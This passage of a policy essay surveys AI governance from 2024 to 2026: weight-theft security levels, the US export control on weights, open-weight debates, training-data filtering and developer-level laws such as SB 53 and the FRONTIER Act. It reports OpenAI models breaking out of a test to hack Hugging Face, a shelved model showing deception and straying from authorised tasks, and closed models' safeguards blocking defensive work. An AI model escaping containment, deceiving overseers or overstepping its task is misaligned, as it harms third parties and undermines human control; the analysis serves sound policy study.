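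A thief who copies a closed model's weights closes that gap at once. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building. The report also sets out five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop. Level 1 should stop an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to spend. Level 3 should stop a criminal gang or a company insider. Level 5 should stop the most capable states when the theft is one of their top priorities, with perhaps 1,000 specialists and a budget of up to $1 billion.

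A developer reaches higher security levels by keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people and programs read them, and encrypting them even while the model runs. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought that level 5 was not yet achievable and would take years of work, with help from national security agencies.

Legislators could use the levels as fairly precise requirements. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights, but lets the developer set the standard. A law could instead require level 3 for any model above a compute threshold and level 4 for models that show dangerous abilities in testing. Auditors could check most of the measures, since access lists and server settings leave records. The measures would mainly hinder research, because engineers who study or improve a model need to work with its weights every day.

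Such a duty is meant to protect a file, but it regulates what the company does. It works only against theft and doesn't stop a developer from giving the weights away.

### The first export control on weights

The Biden administration issued the first export control on model weights in its last full week in office. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, added entry 4E091 to the US control list. The entry covers the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The letter E marks it as technology, so the bureau treated weights as information rather than software.

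The bureau chose to control weights because the other parts of a model are easier to get. Developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, and a rival can work out much of the rest. To produce new weights, the rival would need thousands of advanced chips for several months, and the same rule restricted exports of those chips. The bureau left out models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers had similar models.

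The requirements for exporters depended on where the weights were going and who would receive them. Companies based in the United States or 18 listed allies, such as Japan and Germany, could receive weights without a licence almost anywhere outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The exporter first had to make sure the recipient had taken certain security measures. For almost everyone else, the bureau would refuse a licence by default. An American company could therefore have stored its weights in a secure data centre in India to serve customers there, but an Indian company that wanted its own copy would probably have been refused.

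The rule also covered weights trained abroad if the developer used chips made with American technology, as nearly all developers of such large models did. It put no new limits on using a model over the internet. Companies based in the United States or a listed ally could show weights to their foreign employees without a licence, although insiders are one of the main threats in RAND's report. Requiring a licence for each foreign engineer would have been a heavy burden on laboratories that recruit worldwide.

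### Two exemptions for open models

The control did not apply to published weights, in line with the long-standing exclusion for published technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security also exempted fine-tuned versions of published weights if the extra training stayed within the higher of two limits: 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. If training such a model took 2 × 10^26 operations, a company could add up to 5 × 10^25.

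Closed models trained with fewer operations than the same reference figure were exempt from the export controls. If the figure had been 2 × 10^26, for example, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would have been exempt even though it was above the basic threshold. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download.

This is sensible, but it makes the control temporary for any given model, and foreign companies partly determine how long it lasts. If Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, published a model as good as a controlled American one, the American model would no longer be controlled. Given the gaps measured in 2026, that would usually happen within a year. Based on Kaplan's disclosure of December 2026, most of that year's Claude models fell below the basic threshold, so the control would never have covered them.

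Critics thought the exemption for published weights was too generous. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, criticises it for leaving most open-source AI development outside the export rules. Oddly, a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Brazil, but not to publish them for every company and government in the world to take.

The bureau said it accepted this because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now". Small companies had used open models to build some of the best translation tools, and independent researchers used them to study safety. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* gives a more practical reason, that nobody can contain weights once they are published. That justifies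 leaving alone weights that are already public, but it is a weaker reason for letting a developer publish new ones, which can still be contained.

### An unenforced rule

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The security measures for weights stored abroad had a later deadline, January 2026, so no one had yet been required to adopt them.

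A year later, the department still had not formally rescinded the rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires an agency to send a new rule to Congress before it can take effect, and Congress can pass a resolution to cancel the rule, subject to the President's veto.

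The office found on 12 May 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury, that the plan to rescind the rule was not yet a final decision and so could not be reviewed. The order not to enforce the rule could be reviewed, because it told officials to ignore the rule for every company from then on. An agency can decide not to pursue a particular exporter, but this order in effect suspended the regulation. Commerce had also said that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which made it hard to argue that the announcement was only about internal procedure. The department had not sent the announcement to Congress.

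Pillsbury concludes that the rule is still legally in force, although nobody enforces it. The government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so a company that sent controlled weights abroad without a licence in late 2025 could in theory be penalised until late 2030, though it could argue that it had relied on the announcement. Few companies have weights that the entry covers, so the confusion matters more for chip exporters, whose products the same rule restricts.

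Nobody knows how well the control would have worked. Its history does show that an administration can suspend an export rule with a press release, at least for a year. A statutory duty would have been harder to drop.

### What a government can do after publication

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Removing that model from the main download sites would make it harder to find but would not affect existing copies.

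Developers can attach conditions to published weights, as Meta did with LLaMA, but most do not. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable-use policy. About 61% had a permissive open-source licence, which lets people use the model for anything and so tends to override such a policy. These licences also rest on copyright, which may not cover weights because no human wrote them. Even where the terms are binding, the developer usually cannot find out who is breaking them.

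Companies that run open models for other people are easier to regulate. Running one copy of the one-terabyte model described earlier takes 13 high-end chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which rent for $26 an hour at $2 per chip. Many businesses would rather pay a cloud company by the word. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can host open-weight models. A government could require such hosts to screen requests for help with weapons, keep records or drop a model that failed a safety test. Criminals could still rent chips and run the model themselves, unless the cloud company checked what its customers were running.

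A rule on publication has no such power over foreign developers. Moonshot does not need US permission to post weights in China, and it has a commercial reason to post them. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the Chinese strategy of giving away weights and selling the technology around them to Huawei's strategy in telecoms. American law can keep such a model off American servers, but it can't stop people elsewhere from downloading it. The Chinese government could stop them, and in October it drafted its own control on weights.

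### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the file

People who have a model's weights can remove the safeguards that its developer trained into it, so a developer who wants a published model to stay safe may do better to keep some knowledge out of it from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from all of the text, and the others learned from filtered versions.

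The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained too few of these words to need further checking. A small language model then selected which of the rest to remove. The two stages together took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model. The researchers also tried a cruder filter that skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search flagged. It removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set, many of them harmless.

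The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which a model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, but their general knowledge did not suffer.

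The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training.

O'Brien and colleagues do not think 10,000 training steps is a lot. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get, because the biology texts and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise. A state weapons programme already has that expertise, so filtering mainly protects against amateurs.

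The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it, such as through a search tool. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of such material, helped with this problem, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied documents. The experiment also used small models and quiz questions. A model that fails a quiz may still help with laboratory work, and a larger model might work out missing facts from the rest of its training data.

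Later results are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering, and poorly on narrow topics and on general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. One team found that a form of filtering made no useful difference to OpenAI's gpt-oss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise calls the method promising for broad areas of knowledge but less effective for narrow behaviours. Hacking may be the hardest case, because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers.

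*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens from training data, instead of whole documents, to reduce the loss of harmless text. In tests that used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, token filtering suppressed the unwanted ability with less damage to related ones than document filtering did.

Filtering training data is unusual among the things legislators could regulate because it happens during development but its effect stays in the weights. A rule requiring filters on a hosted model's answers stops working when someone downloads the weights, but a rule on training data would keep working, at least for a while, on every copy. The training-data rule would be hard to enforce without access to the company's records. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers say they filter their training data, but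 none explains exactly what it removed or how well that worked. Requiring developers to disclose this to a regulator would be a modest first step.

### The dispute over open weights in 2026

*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the American and Chinese governments had both signalled that they might limit open-weight models. In Washington the debate was mostly about Chinese models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists proposals ranging from informal pressure and disclosure rules to a national emergency declaration restricting business with them. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The signatories accepted that the models carried "real and distinct risks", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable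 to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good", as SiliconANGLE reported. This leaves open what to do about models that have such capabilities. Both sides of the argument have a commercial interest in it, since Anthropic sells closed models that compete with free ones and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones.

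In the autumn the debate turned to what the law could achieve. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate because developers need them before they have any weights to publish. There is some evidence that controlling chips works. Tom's Hardware reports that tighter rules on renting chips in Asia have delayed releases by Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. Large hosts are another candidate, for the reasons given above.

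In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own technology. The answers depend on which act the law forbids. If it survived a First Amendment challenge, a ban on publishing weights would bind American developers such as Meta and Amazon, but not Moonshot. A ban on hosting them would cover the cloud companies and, through those companies, many business users.

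To reach private copies, the law would have to ban possession. The UK has made it an offence to possess AI models built to generate child abuse images, but those models have no lawful use outside approved testing. By contrast, many companies build products on Alibaba's Qwen models, which have passed a billion downloads, according to National Law Review. The police could not search that many computers, and nearly everyone they caught would be doing something harmless. A ban would also be unpopular abroad, because neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch off a downloaded model.

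A less drastic policy is to set conditions before release, while they can still have an effect. The Trump administration has a voluntary safety review for new models, but it apparently leaves out open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it should include them. The exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds, because mistakes about open models are harder to correct. CFG proposes tiers of openness that depend on how safe a developer has shown its model to be. The Manhattan Institute would give American laboratories antitrust protection if they released open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The main aim of this proposal is to win users back from Chinese models, but the evaluations would be useful in any case.

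Opponents of restrictions reply that restricting model weights would make AI less safe. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, point out that DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. The experiments on filtering also depended on full access to the weights. People who defend computer networks need such access too. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it looked like an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further and argues that government restrictions are currently a greater risk than open models.

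The research argument is persuasive against a general ban, but less so against withholding the few models that fail a test for dangerous abilities, because researchers can learn a lot from weaker ones. For work that needs the strongest models, a company could share the weights with approved researchers only, but Meta tried that with LLaMA and the weights leaked in about a week. Letting outside researchers run their experiments on the company's servers would be safer, although the company would then decide who could study its model and might see the results first.

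## Rules on the developer and its process, 2024 to 2026

Much of what makes a model safe or dangerous happens inside the company that builds it, before anyone can steal the model's weights or misuse the product. The company picks the data, chooses the tests, and decides whether its own engineers may use the model while testing continues. The EU, California and New York have adopted rules about these decisions, and a bill before the US Congress would go further than any of them. In all four, coverage still depends partly on how much compute went into a company's model.

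### The comparison with banks and drug makers

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's 2025 proposal for entity-based regulation begins by comparing how the US regulates medicines and banks. Regulators approve medicines one product at a time. Drugs take a long time to develop, and once a pill has left the factory, the manufacturer's later actions seldom make it riskier. A bank's products, however, change quickly, and a failure in the bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. US law therefore places many duties on the bank itself and varies them with its size.

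Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier AI company is more like the bank. Users keep finding ways past a model's safeguards, and hidden text on a web page can make an AI agent act against its user, so the company has to monitor a model for as long as it sells it. If a company uses a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its makers did not want, to train the next model or to monitor the company's security, the damage will spread beyond one product.

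The comparison with bank supervision suits hosted models. A published model is closer to the pill, since its developer can no longer control it, although anyone who downloads the model can also modify it. Bank supervisors also have tested measures, such as the ratio of a bank's capital to its assets, and AI regulators have nothing comparable. Even with those measures, the Federal Reserve failed to prevent Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023, though it had identified some of the bank's weaknesses.

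Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A finance department can work this out without deciding whether synthetic data counts towards a training run. Budgets also change more slowly than training methods, and start-ups can see that they are exempt. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators have long dealt with this. Banking law has tests for who controls a group of firms, and labour law has tests for whether they really operate as one business. There are also so few companies at the frontier that an attempt would be easy to notice.

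What triggers the duties matters less than what they can cover. Besides the theft of an algorithmic secret, Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company that vets its staff badly and hires someone who sabotages the systems its safety depends on. Another company quietly abolishes the internal body meant to prevent such things. Testing either company's models would not reveal these problems. They also describe a company that owns a very capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass its own test, but letting them work together is dangerous.

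A rule about models must also define when a model is new. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and re-package their models. If every small change made a model new, they would have to report each one, but a looser definition would miss important changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a company report at regular intervals on any new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or selling, and again before any decision likely to raise the risk substantially. It would then make no legal difference whether an update counted as a new model.

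They leave open how demanding the duties should be. The duties could range from simple disclosure to something like the constant inspection of nuclear power plants. In between, a law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for the riskiest decisions.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act leaves much of the detail about general-purpose models to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the act. A company that refuses, as Meta did, has to show compliance some other way. The code's safety chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, so whether it covers a company depends on the company's model, usually on whether training it took more than the 10^25 operations discussed earlier.

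The company must set out in advance, in a safety and security framework, what levels of risk it will accept. It must then assess each model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and large-scale manipulation of people. If a model exceeds the company's own limit, the company must reduce the risk before going ahead. It must send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time of release. It must also let independent evaluators test the model, unless it can show that the model is as safe as an earlier one or that it could not find a qualified evaluator. It has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five to report a serious security breach, such as theft of the weights.

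The code prescribes in some detail how a company should make decisions about risk, but lets the company choose its own risk limit. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 sets thresholds for both the model (10^26 operations) and the company ($500 million in revenue). The state code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines catastrophic risk to include dangers from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a large developer's safety framework must cover more than release. A developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the act. The act does not require an outside audit. It protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger, and it requires large developers to give them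 an anonymous way to report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to drop that ban and replace much of the text with language close to California's, including the $500 million revenue test.

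The remaining provisions take effect in January 2027 and are tougher than SB 53 in a few respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The act also creates an oversight office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. This places AI oversight alongside the financial regulation to which Ball and Ramakrishnan compared it.

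Utah nearly passed a similar law. Its HB 286 also combined thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), but died in the state senate after the Trump administration objected. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back next session.

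### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It sorts developers into three tiers, each of which also carries the duties of the tiers below it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out as follows, with money counted over the previous 36 months:

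| Tier | Trigger | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Write, publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register with the government; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
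| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | Give a licensed verifier continuing access to its records and assessments |

The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, and the verifier judges whether that framework and the safeguards are good enough. The bill counts them as good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and up to 90 days on a final one, and would have to justify the order if the company asked for a hearing.

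The FRONTIER Act's spending tests resemble Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, but they apply only to developers that have already met the model test. The bill's figure of a billion dollars over three years is also about a third of theirs. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on research and never trains a model with more than 8 × 10^25 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's statute would cover it, while the FRONTIER Act would impose no duties on it. Such a company is plausible, given how many of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10^26.

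Officials could not correct the problem either. The text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the Commerce Department to review the thresholds every two years, taking account of improvements in algorithms, but allows it only to raise them. To keep covering the same abilities as algorithms improve, the department would need to lower them.

The revenue tests create another gap. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on research and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier. With no release to report on, it would have to file only incident reports with the government. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft had set a higher revenue threshold for large developers, at $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Lowering the threshold was an improvement, but the spending test alone would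 have been simpler and would have covered the laboratory.

As introduced, the bill would also have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, which would have displaced the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not published the full revised text by the end of the month. The federal rules would then be a minimum, so a state could set a lower compute threshold and cover companies that the federal bill misses. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants a single national standard, hoped to avoid such a patchwork.

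The bill's prospects are uncertain. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November, with a possible floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take over both chambers in January, and Representative Ted Lieu, who joins their House leadership, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill.

### The breach at Hugging Face

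In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. One of the models was unreleased, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and no customer had misused a product, so a law about release or customers' use would not have applied. A columnist in the L.A. Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) said that a human who did the same could be said to have committed a string of white-collar felonies, but hacking laws generally require that a person meant to break in.

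SB 53 covers a developer's internal activities, but it might not have required OpenAI to report the breach, because the act counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, three of the FRONTIER Act's four kinds of incident require no harm, and companies would have 72 hours to report.

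The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a powerful system. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach that prompted the bill began inside a test, so on a plain reading the bill would not cover a similar event.

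A report to the government also comes after the damage. Preventing a breach like this one would take a rule about the test itself, such as a required check that the test environment can contain the model before anyone gives it a hacking task. Biology laboratories already need suitable containment before they handle a dangerous virus, whatever the purpose of the research. The closest AI proposal comes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who suggested on 30 November that companies should have to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he also raised the idea of a 60-to-90-day waiting period before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors.

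### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to a Wall Street Journal account carried by Reuters, the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

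OpenAI's safety process worked as it should here. The company had paid to train the model, tested it, disliked the results and gave up the launch. This is fair evidence that internal standards can bind a company even when a launch is only weeks away. It is weaker evidence about other companies, or about OpenAI in a worse year, because OpenAI wrote the standard and could have relaxed it. The delay was also short, and a company that expected to lose six months to a rival might have judged the same test results more leniently.

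Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a company must publish a report on a model when it releases the model, so a shelved model never needs one, even if staff keep using it. Both texts do require large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks. That duty may be the most valuable part of either text, because a company's own research may depend heavily on models that outsiders never see.

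### Plans that companies write for themselves

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own safety framework gives the company a reason to write a vague one, with phrases such as "where appropriate" or tests left unspecified. The company can also change commitments it finds inconvenient. Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that makes a major change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days, but does not need anyone's consent.

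An early complaint under SB 53 depended on wording of this kind. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI rated as highly capable at hacking, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. A court would have to decide what the company meant by its own document, which is a poor test of whether a model is safe.

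The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for every framework. But the official who would write them, license the verifiers and receive the reports has little legal basis. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the office's only basis is a single line among the definitions. The June draft had instead given the work to an existing Commerce Department centre, with $300 million over three years.

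Audits are the usual remedy for compliance that exists only on paper. Under the bill, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts, although neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other. This arrangement can fail, as it did when Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts. The verifiers have more reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had already identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

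The current federal arrangement is a voluntary accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September. It includes internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

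An auditor mostly sees what the company shows. After a breach at another firm, the victim has its own records and reasons to talk, but nobody outside the developer would notice a model that misbehaved only on the developer's own servers. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if strict duties began only when a company found a dangerous ability, it would have a reason not to look. Fixed testing dates and protection for employees who speak up both help, but the FRONTIER Act is weaker than California's law on whistleblowing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises it for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The June draft protected them, and Obernolte has a separate whistleblower bill, but that would have to pass too. Independent evaluators with "employee-like access", which Amodei suggests, would be a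 partial substitute for whistleblower protection.

Penalties also need to be large enough to matter to developers. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act would allow $1 million per violation per day, so a 60-day violation could cost $60 million. That is about 3.6% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as very large, which is close to the EU's maximum, but it is minor for the biggest technology companies. The Act would also allow penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, and would make a wilful violation a crime.

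These rules have little enforcement record to judge them by. SB 53 took effect eleven months ago, the Commission gained the power to impose fines four months ago, and New York's act has not yet taken effect.

### Cheap developers, foreign firms and modifiers

A rule that covers only developers who spend heavily misses those who reach the same abilities later for less money. At the chip price and sixfold yearly improvement used earlier, a developer could match a $139 million training run a year later for about $23 million, a little over 2% of Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold. They admit they have no very good answer to this. They say a separate regime for smaller companies might work while there are only a few of them. After that, governments might consider strict limits on who may use or possess powerful models, which would seriously restrict personal liberty. They are more confident about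 spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

These laws cover foreign companies but can be hard to enforce against them. The EU act applies to anyone who places a model on the European market, and the FRONTIER Act applies to developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". A Chinese company that wants American business customers has a reason to comply, but one that only posts its weights on a website in China could ignore the fines. An American verifier would also be unlikely to get ongoing access to records in Beijing.

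It is harder to tell whether someone who modifies another company's model counts as a frontier developer. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count the compute from the original training run together with the compute from any fine-tuning that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". Suppose a start-up downloads an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^22 of its own. On a literal reading, the total exceeds the threshold, so the start-up may have become a frontier developer with reports to file, although it did less than a ten-thousandth of the training. A judge might well decide that only the original company "trained" the model, in which case the start-up would have no reports to file.

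Under the EU's one-third rule, the start-up would have to add more than 4 × 10^25 operations before it took on a provider's duties, and those duties would generally cover only its changes. The rule does not reach people who remove a model's safeguards with little compute. A stricter reading of the American texts would do no better in practice, because someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will not publish a transparency report.

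The original developer is the only company in that chain that a regulator can find before anything goes wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing a model's weights is one of the changes that can require a new risk assessment and public report, even if the company has sold the model as a hosted service for months. Commerce could use its minimum requirements to make the developer include a version of the model with the safeguards removed in that assessment.

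## Controls on know-how: research results, staff and skill

Guarding a model's weights does not protect the methods used to make the model, which are part of the developer's know-how. Some know-how is public, such as the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all current language models use. Some is written down but secret, such as the exact mixture of data a company trained on. Much know-how is code, which records a method and carries it out. The rest is tacit knowledge. An experienced engineer may sense that a sudden jump in a model's error comes from a faulty chip, or that a trick which works on a small model will fail on a large one, but be unable to say exactly why.

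Most of the evidence on whether governments can control knowledge comes from nuclear weapons.

### Copying the atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that building nuclear weapons depends so much on tacit knowledge that the world could partly "uninvent" them. If the weapons laboratories stopped designing bombs and trained no successors, the skill would be lost when the last designers died. A later programme would have to reinvent much of it.

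Their best evidence is what happened to people who already had the plans. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States was about to test. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave them top priority, but copying the bomb took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on it, according to the pair's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

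Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* adds the example of Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952. Its designers could read everything the first laboratory had written down, but their first two tests failed. In one of them, the explosion was too weak to bring down the test tower.

None of these cases isolates the effect of skill. The Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country ruined by war, and the Livermore designers had chosen unfamiliar materials and techniques. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. The evidence better supports Dennis's more modest conclusion that a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, but probably doesn't stop. The delay gives other governments time to think and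 respond.

Stolen know-how can even slow a programme down. A.Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment, took centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco, which had abandoned the design. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan needed six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed a simpler type on their own needed two years on average.

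*Examining intangible controls* (Stewart, 2016), a King's College London study of export controls on knowledge, describes how Chinese companies bought foreign equipment, took over foreign firms and hired outside experts to learn to make carbon fibre. They still could make grades above the common industrial ones only in small batches. Stewart concludes that the controls are imperfect but important. Because they do little against hackers, he suggests that companies holding controlled technology should also have to meet a security standard, like the one that protects credit card data.

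*Catalogue of Case Studies on Intangible Technology Transfers* (Scott, Peel and colleagues, 2020) collects 14 cases from universities and research institutes. In one, North Korean students at an Italian graduate school switched from advanced physics to neuroscience and mathematics after concerns about sanctions. In another, Georgia Tech accidentally put restricted course materials on the public web. The cases help show how knowledge gets out, but we can't use them to measure how much the controls slow anyone down, because nobody knows how many transfers went unnoticed.

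### When skill becomes code

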